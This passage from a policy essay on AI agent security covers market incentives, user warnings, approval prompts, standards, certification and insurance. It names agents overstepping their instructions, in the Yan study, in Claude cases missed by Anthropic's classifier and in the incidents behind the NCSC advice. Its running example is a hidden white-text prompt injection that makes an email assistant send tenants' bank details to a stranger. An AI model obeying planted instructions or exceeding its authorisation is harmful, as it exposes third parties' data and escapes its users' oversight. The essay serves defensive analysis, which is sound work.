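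Companies can also reasonably say that they are giving people what they want. An agent that can read everything and rarely interrupts is more useful than one that keeps asking for permission. OpenClaw is good evidence of this demand, because many people adopted it despite its author's warning. A customer who understands the danger and accepts it for convenience has made a reasonable choice, at least when only her own data is at risk. The defence is weaker when customers can't judge the danger, and it doesn't justify the risk to the tenants whose details are on Dana's drive.

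The conflict between usefulness and security may also be smaller than developers think. Twelve of the IBM developers said that controls reduced performance, while Hong and colleagues found that agents with a fixed job did at least as well with checks in ordinary code. These results are compatible because many of IBM's controls were different and some of its agents had broader jobs. But a company that assumes every control reduces performance will overestimate the drawbacks of security and leave out some controls that would have been worth adding.

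### Customers and regulators who push for security

Commercial pressure can also favour security. Several IBM developers prioritised a risk because clients cared about it. One ranked leaks of personal data higher because clients "are always concerned" about sharing information such as identity numbers with outside tools. Another said that clients in regulated industries needed a record of every step an agent took. Thirteen of the 35 developers ranked risks partly by whether they would put users off.

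Business customers therefore partly solve Akerlof's problem. They can ask questions before they buy and refuse to sign without good answers, which most private users can't do. A large contract can easily be worth more than the $2 million in extra profit that would change the decision in the worked example.

Buyers may not learn much from the answers, however, since many developers offer general compliance certificates, which are weak evidence of how well an agent resists attack. The person who chooses the product also may not be the one who suffers if it fails. Anderson observed that managers often buy from big-name suppliers even when they know the product is poor, because nobody gets fired for it.

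Regulation also affected how developers ranked risks. Eleven of the IBM developers ranked them partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking the rules, and Lee and colleagues name the EU's data protection law and its AI Act as important influences. This fits the economic argument, because a fine makes the company bear more of the harm and so makes the risk more expensive to ignore. But the developers were explaining how they ranked risks, and the study doesn't establish that the law led them to build better controls.

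Lee and colleagues conclude that developers met more obstacles than encouragement unless they could connect a risk to business success. On that view, market pressure encourages developers to prevent the security failures that customers notice or regulators punish, rather than discouraging security in general. Developers have less reason to prevent a prompt injection that quietly harms a third party, because customers don't notice it and regulators often don't punish it.

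### What would show cause and effect

The cases above can't show how often commercial pressure leads to neglect, because researchers and reporters chose them after finding something wrong. Nobody has gathered a comparable set of products that companies launched quickly and securely, or slowly and with serious flaws. The speed at which Anthropic built Cowork looks like a sign of neglect because PromptArmor showed that a file could be stolen, but the same speed would have been a selling point if PromptArmor had found nothing.

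Better evidence would come from internal records showing that managers knew about a flaw, had a workable fix, and chose to launch sooner instead of using it. Researchers could also compare similar agents whose makers bear different shares of the loss, as Anderson did with the banks. Neither kind of evidence is available for the agents described here.

Commercial pressure very likely contributes to weak security in some teams, since developers in the IBM interviews said that business priorities and deadlines had delayed their work on risks. It isn't the only cause, because OpenClaw's developers shipped dangerous defaults without any sales target. It also doesn't always prevent good security, as OpenAI invested heavily in securing Atlas while competing in a commercial market. How much commercial pressure contributes across the industry is unknown.

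Different causes of weak security need different remedies. Liability law might make companies pay for more of the harm their agents cause, which would give a company that already knows about a security control a reason to build it. This would do less for a team that doesn't know its agent has a flaw. That team needs training, outside testing or ready-made tools. No penalty can make a company fix a problem that nobody yet knows how to fix, although it might persuade the company to sell a less powerful agent.

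## Can users protect themselves if they are warned?

Governments and companies often respond to insecure technology by telling people to be careful, which is cheaper than rebuilding a product and needs no new law. This advice can come through a public campaign, training at work, a warning inside a product or a label at the point of sale. Each would have to work in a different way to prevent the attack on Dana, whose email assistant sent her tenants' bank details to a stranger.

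A campaign would have to reach Dana before she connected the assistant to her firm's shared drive, and persuade her to give up a useful feature because of an attack she had never seen. Training would have to teach her to recognise the malicious email, which was hardly possible because the instructions were in white text and the assistant read the message for her. A warning would have to appear before the file was sent, and make clear what the file contained and that she had never written to the recipient. A label would have to lead her firm to choose a safer assistant when buying one.

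### Public campaigns

*Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns* (Bada, Sasse and Nurse, 2019) reviews psychological research to explain why campaigns often fail to change what people do. Information is rarely enough. People also have to accept that the advice applies to them, understand how to follow it, and be willing to do so despite other demands on them. Many can answer questions about security correctly but still don't act accordingly. Frightening people often doesn't help, because those who feel overwhelmed may stop trying to protect themselves.

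The review recommends feedback and simple, consistent rules that people can follow. It also objects to much of the official advice. Telling people to use strong passwords, for example, gives them work that service providers and product vendors should do.

This was a literature review, not a trial, and Bada and colleagues acknowledge that a public campaign's effect is hard to measure. An employer can count the phishing emails its staff open, but nobody can easily do that for a whole country. The case against campaigns therefore rests more on theory and experience than on measured failures. Still, it would be hard to find a simple rule for a campaign about agents. "Don't connect an assistant to sensitive files" is clear, but Dana's firm connected one partly so that it could find documents for her.

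### Training at work

The evidence on training is much better, because employers can assign staff to different groups at random. Many employers send fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent ten different fake emails to more than 19,500 employees. The control group saw only an error page if they clicked. The other four groups got lessons, which differed in whether they were interactive and whether they discussed the email the person had just fallen for.

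The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. In the control group, fewer than 2% clicked on a fake message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. More than half of all employees clicked at least once during the trial. The organisation also required general security training every year, and people who had finished it recently did no better than those who had finished it long before.

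The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests, but Ho and colleagues point out that these employees may have been more careful to begin with.

An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had a worse result. A company gave lessons to half of its participating employees, and 801 people in that half clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a modest benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing again worked just as well, so the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than the lesson.

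All these results come from employees and may not carry over to consumers. A person at home has no employer to assign lessons, but may be more careful with her own money than with her employer's network. Phishing is also easier to train for than prompt injection, because the victim of a phishing email sees the message and decides whether to click, while Dana's assistant acted on text she couldn't see.

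### Why people may be right to ignore advice

Security experts have often attributed such results to lazy users. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ignoring security advice is often rational, because following it takes more effort than it saves.

He gave the example of an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. That averages six minutes a year per user, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses up more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. He estimated that total fraud at PayPal came to about 13 cents per active user in a year, or roughly one minute's pay at the minimum wage. American banks also refunded most victims of online fraud, so customers had even less to gain from being careful.

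The argument depends on the size of the loss, and some losses from agents, such as a leaked document, are much harder to repair than a stolen payment, which a bank can refund. The loss may also fall mostly on other people. If a leak ruins Dana's afternoon but costs her tenants thousands of euros, checking every message could be worthwhile for the whole group but not for her. This weakens Herley's case that the advice is bad, but it strengthens his prediction that people won't follow it.

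### Browser warnings that people heed

People heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, using data from users who had agreed to share it. When the browser warned that a site carried malware or was a phishing site, only 9% to 23% of users continued, depending on the browser and the type of warning.

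Users were less careful about warnings that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity. In Firefox, 33% continued past these warnings, and in Chrome 70.2% did. Such warnings often appear because an honest site is badly configured, while the malware and phishing warnings were almost always right. The gap between the two browsers may instead come from their designs. Firefox required three clicks to continue and remembered the user's choice, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt found signs that people pay less attention the more warnings they see, and that technically skilled users ignore warnings more often.

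Google later redesigned Chrome's warning. In an experiment reported in Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*, 30.9% of users heeded the old version and 58.3% heeded the new one. After the general release, the share who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. The new design worked by making the safe choice prominent and the unsafe one harder to find, but users didn't understand the danger much better.

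These were ordinary people using their own browsers, so the results probably apply to consumers better than the phishing trials do. They also suggest that a good warning for an agent would appear rarely, when the software has a specific reason for concern, and would recommend the safe choice. For example, before sending the bank details, Dana's assistant could have warned her that a confidential file was about to go to an address she had never used, with "Don't send" as the most prominent button. The developer would first need code that detects when a confidential file is being sent to a new address.

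### Approval prompts

Most agents ask for approval less selectively. They prompt the user before every action of a certain kind, usually without any sign that this particular one is dangerous. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a model, which gave them little insight or control. For the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions.

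Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, so they were willing to refuse when the decision was larger. Many users had also stopped seeing prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

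To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

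Anthropic published these results to justify making automatic review the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Akhawe and Felt describe the same problem with studies of browser warnings. In laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants continued past Firefox warnings, while only 33% of users ignored similar warnings in real life. Programmers protecting their own files might therefore do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do much better for the prompt to be a dependable defence.

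Better prompts do help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem from the request alone. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

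| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

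The last prompt stated that the attachment came from the full invoice data. Its advantage over the log could be due to chance, but the improvement from the first row to the last is large. People given the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, including 7 of the 40 that were obviously dangerous, like the one in Dana's case, where the recipient was a stranger. Real users may do worse, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and someone who has just approved a hundred harmless actions has less reason to be suspicious.

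The programmers in Anthropic's study had to judge technical commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, with its actions described in plain English. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. Of the 34 people in that group, 12 let the assistant read private messages and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

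Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This could have spared them repeated decisions, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action individually. No attacker was involved, and some of the approvals may have been sensible. For instance, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome.

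Complaints from actual users point to similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever the script contains.

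Herley's reasoning explains why people switch prompts off. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the log cut unsafe approvals by about two-fifths compared with the short description, but each decision took 22 seconds longer. Someone who sees 20 prompts a day would spend more than seven extra minutes on them daily, or about 45 hours a year. Few people will accept that to prevent an attack they have never experienced. If the agent worked in a sandbox, the developer could drop many of the prompts, because a mistake there would do less damage.

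Anthropic made automatic review the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. This is a reasonable response to evidence that people approve nearly everything, but the classifier that decides instead also makes mistakes, as Rehberger's attack on auto mode demonstrated. In March, the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

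### Advice to watch for suspicious behaviour

When Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for working with files, it published safety advice for users. *Using Cowork safely* tells them to avoid giving the agent access to sensitive files such as financial documents, limit the browser extension to trusted sites, and "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

Cowork was meant for office workers. Willison objected that it wasn't "fair to tell regular non-programmer users" to look for signs of prompt injection, according to NineTwoThree's *Claude Cowork Safety*. To follow that advice, a user would have to know what prompt injection is and be able to tell a malicious step from an odd but legitimate one. She would also have to watch the agent as it worked and react before it finished, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating the task.

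Several studies support Willison. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) had people watch agents carry out tasks, some of which contained privacy or security attacks. Afterwards, the participants were as willing to delegate such tasks as before. This was probably because many hadn't noticed the attacks, though the study couldn't confirm that.

People can also miss a leak when they read the agent's finished work. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), participants compared a message they had written with an agent's version. The agent's version disclosed more private information, in text the participants could read, even though no attacker had interfered with the agent. Almost half preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. If people sent the versions they preferred, the share of harmful disclosures would rise from 15.7% to at least 38.4%, and to 55.0% if they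 also sent the agent's version whenever they thought both were good.

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent, on sites that used manipulative designs. According to Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. A person supervising an agent can at least see a manipulative web page, unlike the white text in Dana's email.

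Experience doesn't make people permanently vigilant either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or busy they were. People are therefore unlikely to be watching closely when an attack looks like routine work.

The companies are right to disclose the danger, and parts of Anthropic's advice are sound. Keeping financial documents out of the agent's folder takes one decision and works even if the user never thinks about prompt injection again. But Anthropic also tells users to monitor for suspicious actions, which they must do for as long as they use the product. A developer that records every tool call can still struggle to detect an attack, so it can hardly expect an office worker to detect one by watching the screen.

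### What a security label could truthfully state

Security labels are meant to change what people buy, which would give developers a reason to improve their products. This doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack. A reliable label would ease the market-for-lemons problem by helping buyers recognise secure products.

Singapore has run a Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for smart home devices and similar products since 2020. It is voluntary for most of them. The label has four levels. For the lower two, the maker declares that it has met requirements such as avoiding shared default passwords, providing updates and designing the product with security in mind. For the third level, a laboratory also examines the software, and for the fourth, it tries to break into the device. A label lasts up to three years, as long as the maker keeps supporting the device.

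The United States has made less progress. The Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices, the Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024. UL Solutions, the company chosen as the scheme's lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025 after the commission began investigating its ties to China. No product carried the mark at that point.

Experiments suggest that buyers would take a label into account. In a 2020 study, Philipp Morgner and colleagues asked more than 1,400 people to choose between devices that differed in several ways, including how long the maker guaranteed security updates. The update period accounted for 8% to 35% of the choice, and mattered most for devices that people already considered risky. These choices were hypothetical, and people may care less about security when spending their own money. Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues reduced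 that problem in 2023 by giving 180 participants a financial reason to state honestly what they would pay. The participants still offered significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. But they placed the least value on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, mainly because they found it inconvenient. A label can therefore encourage companies to invest in the protections buyers like, even if others might protect them better.

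An agent is harder to label than a camera. Its developer may change the model, the tools and the permissions every week, so a laboratory's result from March may not apply in April. Users can also add tools that the laboratory never tested, so no one could honestly label an agent as safe from prompt injection.

A label could still include narrower claims that remain true after an update, such as how long the developer will provide security fixes and how quickly it will repair serious flaws. It could also list limits enforced by ordinary code, such as "asks before sending files to a new address" or "cannot read files outside the folder you choose", provided the developer would lose the label for removing them. Test results would need a date and a version number, and a link to the latest results would be more useful than a printed score. Most buyers won't open the link, but reviewers and business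 customers might.

The line about new addresses could help a firm compare two email assistants, because that limit would have stopped the file from going out without Dana's knowledge. She might still have approved it. An assistant labeled as blocking such files by default would offer better protection but would probably be less convenient.

### Where awareness can help

People seem better at making a few large decisions than hundreds of small ones. In Yan's experiment, 10 of the 35 people who set rules chose "never" for access to private information, while only 6 of the 105 rules about spending, sending and deleting were "never". Such a rule stayed in force however tired the user later became. The users who rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans also took some decisions seriously, although many of them probably rejected a plan because it was poor, not dangerous.

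A campaign would therefore do the most good if it focused on what people install and which accounts they connect. Keeping the assistant off the shared drive would have protected Dana's tenants even if she didn't recognise the attack, though it would also have made the assistant less useful. This kind of advice won't reach everyone. OpenClaw became popular despite its author's warning, although nobody knows how many people heeded it.

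Users' awareness can also affect developers, since those interviewed at IBM gave more attention to risks that worried their customers. Customers who have heard of prompt injection can ask a seller what stops the assistant from sending files to strangers, even if they can't spot a hidden instruction themselves. People who understand the problem may also support laws that protect those who never get to ask, such as Dana's tenants. Researchers have not measured how much public concern about agents changes products or laws.

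## Can buyers, auditors and insurers require security without a new law?

A customer can refuse to buy an assistant until the seller explains what stops it from sending files to strangers, and a large customer can write the answer into the contract. This requires a description of good security that both sides accept. Government agencies and standards bodies published several such descriptions in 2025 and 2026, all voluntary.

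### Advice and standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US agency that writes technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. CAISI, part of NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative would support industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST began by asking the public about agent security and how agents should identify themselves. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises voluntary guidelines, and security evaluations that could help consumers compare products.

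NIST's planned control overlays would give developers and deployers more guidance. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls adapted to one kind of system. The controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue. The project proposes overlays for five uses, including single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. But on 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* still described both agent overlays as proposals and offered an outline only for predictive AI. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December, to give later standards a common vocabulary.

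The overlays get their odd name from an executive order of September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI also has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research.

The most detailed advice for agents already on sale is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and its partner agencies released on 1 May. The agencies ask developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and to build in logging by default. They ask vendors and operators to set agents to stop and consult a person when a case is uncertain. They also say that people should approve high-impact actions, and that the system's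 designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest that operators consult the design advice when choosing an agent, and that buyers consult guidance on software bills of materials, which list a product's components. With such a list, a customer could have checked quickly whether an agent contained LiteLLM, the package that attackers compromised in March 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued a national edition of the same advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July and revised it in September. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring either edition.

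The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed on 20 August with interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice responded to several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. The NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy a job needs, and not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, it recommends a sandbox, a network that allows only listed connections, short-lived credentials, a named person in charge, and a way to stop the agent immediately. IBM's testers had found several of these controls missing from commercial products. The NCSC is still writing the formal guidance that will replace this advice.

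In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) added ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, such as preserving evidence and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though deployers may use them. The practices cover only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. They would therefore apply to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face but not to the theft from Dana's firm, because a stranger's email directed her assistant.

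### A European standard with checkable duties

The document best suited to an audit is EN 304 223, which the European standards organisation ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. It was developed from the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* and a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It covers AI systems in general and gives separate duties to developers and "system operators", who are roughly the deployers. Each provision uses either "shall", for a requirement on anyone claiming to meet the standard, or "should", for a recommendation.

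ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers and operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. Developers must test whatever they release and tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass those warnings to users. The duty to warn suits prompt injection, which developers can reduce but can't rule out. Operators must also keep logs. The document recommends, but doesn't require, using independent testers and testing again after a major update.

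A company that relies on human oversight to control a risk has to design and verify technical measures that make the oversight effective. This requirement would be demanding for many agents. A developer that relies on approval prompts would presumably need evidence that people refuse dangerous requests, but only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's study refused them.

Other provisions are less strict. Operators can consider the cost of a control, in line with their own tolerance for risk. Dana's firm could therefore reject a control as too expensive without considering how much risk her tenants would tolerate. An operator that uses a poorly documented or insecure component has to justify the choice in writing and add other safeguards, but ETSI gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification.

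National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. This requirement didn't make the standard law. Companies can use harmonised standards to show that they comply with particular EU laws, but the Estonian edition of EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation connected with it.

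### From recommendation to condition of sale

Any of these documents can become binding on a developer that wants a particular customer. Suppose a hospital group is buying an email assistant for 20,000 staff:

1. Its security team takes a general recommendation, such as least privilege, and turns it into a term that someone can check. For example, the assistant may not send a patient's file outside the group without a manager's approval, and code outside the model has to enforce this.
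2. The group puts the term in its invitation to suppliers. A supplier that won't accept it can't bid.
3. Before the group signs, an auditor hides instructions in test emails and checks whether a file gets out. The auditor also examines the code that is supposed to stop it.
4. The contract lets the group leave and recover its costs if the supplier later removes the control or fails another test.

A supplier could promise, in the words of EN 304 223, that its system is designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but nobody can currently guarantee that for prompt injection, and an auditor would struggle to disprove it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that gaps in evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". An auditor could much more easily check whether one kind of file can reach one kind of address, though passing that test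 is little evidence that a system resists other attacks.

A common standard also lets smaller customers combine their bargaining power. In the earlier example, a developer saved $2 million by leaving out $4 million worth of controls, and few customers bring in that much profit on their own. But if 50 customers who each bring in $50,000 in profit refuse to buy without the same controls, the developer stands to lose $2.5 million. If each customer wants something different, the engineering costs more and less profit depends on meeting each demand.

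### Government and company purchasing

Governments are among the largest software buyers, and some already make security a condition of purchase. US federal agencies have to protect their systems with controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Most cloud services also need authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP before agencies can use them, and FedRAMP has traditionally checked them against the same catalogue. A private company doesn't have to follow the catalogue unless it wants to sell to the government. Overlays for agents could become requirements in the same way, but only after NIST finishes them and agencies adopt them.

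The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's agent standards to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions, and urges institutions to help shape the standards early. This is a forecast from a firm that advises such institutions. Still, purchasing is one of the few strong tools that fit current US policy. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

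Britain has required its Cyber Essentials certificate for some government contracts since 2014. The certificate covers basics such as firewalls, updates and access control, so it would do more to protect the computers around an agent than the agent itself. A public buyer can also press its suppliers without a formal requirement. HTN reports that NHS England, building on an earlier charter, wrote an open letter to health and care suppliers about their shared responsibility for cyber security and promised "more direct, proportionate engagement". A letter is weaker than a contract term, but suppliers have good reason to consider one from such a large customer.

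Large companies send suppliers security questionnaires and can block products on staff computers. In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers, such as Comet and Atlas, for now. A ban works quickly and doesn't need the developer's cooperation, so it can protect a company even from OpenClaw, which has no seller to negotiate with. But because OpenClaw has no seller, a ban puts little commercial pressure on its developers. Employees can also still connect work accounts from personal laptops.

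Big buyers can also influence companies they never deal with directly. Under EN 304 223, a developer that works with an outside provider has to investigate that provider and should ensure that it follows the standard too. This works well when the provider is a small maker of add-ons, but less well when it supplies the model, because a start-up can't dictate terms to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### What a certificate tests

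Few customers can afford to audit every supplier, so many accept an existing certificate or report from an outside assessor. The most common certificates and reports cover quite different things.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | Requires attacks on the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether the controls a service company describes, such as access reviews, meet criteria set by an American accounting body | No |
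| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether an organisation manages its information security risks systematically | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an organisation has policies, responsibilities and risk assessments for the AI it makes or uses | No |
| AIUC-1 | Whether a particular agent has safeguards for security, reliability and other risks | Yes, by outside testers and at regular intervals |

SOC 2 is the security audit that business customers in the United States request most often. The company describes the system to be examined, and an accountant gives an opinion on its controls as they stood on a single date or over several months. The accountant may look at the results of a penetration test, but SOC 2 doesn't require the company to have tested its agent with instructions hidden in an email.

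These reports still have some value. The GitHub assistant that IBM attacked could reach cloud storage holding other customers' projects, and a careful review of access rights might have caught that. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to say who is responsible for an AI risk. This could help with the unclear ownership that IBM's developers described, but it doesn't ensure that the person responsible fixes the problem.

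AIUC-1 comes closest to what a buyer of agents needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance, introduced it in 2025. Its testers attack the agent itself, so a certificate should be better evidence than written security policies. But a pass covers only the attacks they tried, and in CAISI's tests new attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones. A buyer would want to know which version of the agent the testers attacked, which tools were connected, and how many attempts they made. ETSI has published a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity with EN 304 223.

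The company seeking a certificate usually chooses and pays the assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. Certificates can also attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from the seal, and its issuer did little to keep them out. A certificate for agents can likewise be worse than none if its tests are weak, because buyers may stop asking questions.

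### App stores and agent marketplaces

An app store can refuse to distribute a product, which usually costs a developer more than losing one customer. A store's rules also protect people who could never negotiate a contract. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to get permission before they share personal data with another company's AI. But an assistant that has the user's permission could still obey a hidden instruction. Apple also runs every iPhone app in a sandbox, whether or not the developer wants it. Many agents, however, work through a website or run on a desktop computer, where no store has to approve them.

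Marketplaces for add-ons have a narrower role, because they check what people connect to an agent, not how the agent works. Users can also bypass them, for example by connecting Claude to tools outside Anthropic's directory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that organisations be stricter, letting agents use only approved versions of approved tools and regularly checking that these are still secure. A company can impose this on its staff, but few private users would do it for themselves.

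Websites can also try to shut agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop Comet's agent from shopping on its site, arguing partly that the agent put customers' data at risk. Amazon also sells through its own AI shopping assistant, so it had a commercial reason to block a rival whether or not the risk was serious. A company that runs an app store and makes its own agent can have the same conflict of interest.

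### How insurance could price security

An insurer bases its prices partly on the claims it expects, so if it can tell which agents are more secure, it can charge their developers less. The discount helps pay for the security engineering. An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular control. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began requiring companies to use multi-factor authentication. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, saying the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication.

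An insurer's discount for security controls can't be larger than the claims it expects those controls to prevent. In the earlier example, an agent had a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and its developer would bear 20% of it. Even if a policy covered that whole share, the insurer would expect only $2 million in claims. It could therefore offer at most about $2 million off for controls that cost $4 million, and the developer would still leave them out. Insurance only transfers liability a company already has, so if Dana's tenants can't make the developer pay, the premium won't reflect their losses.

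Insurance can do more to improve security when managers have become complacent. Suppose the developer would bear 60% of the harm from an attack, but after several quiet launches its managers put the chance of one at 3%. They expect to lose $1.8 million, so they skip the controls, which cost $4 million. An insurer that correctly puts the chance at 10% expects $6 million in claims, so it can offer a discount of more than $4 million for adding the controls. It might judge the risk better because it sees claims from many companies. But an insurer that can't tell good security from bad charges everyone the same, which leaves an insured developer with less reason to be careful.

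### Exclusions, new policies and missing loss data

Some insurers are declining to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm connected with generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. An exclusion leaves the loss with the policyholder, which should make it more careful if it knows about the exclusion and could afford the loss. If it can't pay, the people it harmed may get nothing.

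Other firms sell insurance designed for AI and use tests in place of a claims history. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy that covers certain losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. It assesses the product first. The company behind AIUC-1 links its insurance to that standard, so the attacks its testers carry out also help an insurer decide what to charge. If whoever pays the claims has a say in how the testing is done, the testers have a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks.

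Tests measure how often an attack works, but an insurer also needs to know how often attackers will try and how much each success will cost. Car insurers can learn both from millions of past accidents. Public records contain few clear cases of prompt injection against agents, and victims who never notice a theft don't file claims. Agents also change too quickly for last year's losses to be a reliable guide.

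Insurers also risk receiving many claims at once when their customers' agents share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year, so it expects $10 million in claims. If the companies' agents fail independently, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If they all use the same agent, and any attack that works on one works on all, it will probably pay nothing, but it has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Real agents fall between these two cases, because an attack that works on one model often works on others. To avoid the risk of such a large loss in one year, an insurer might cap its cover or exclude AI altogether, even if the average loss were small.

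### Who gets the benefit

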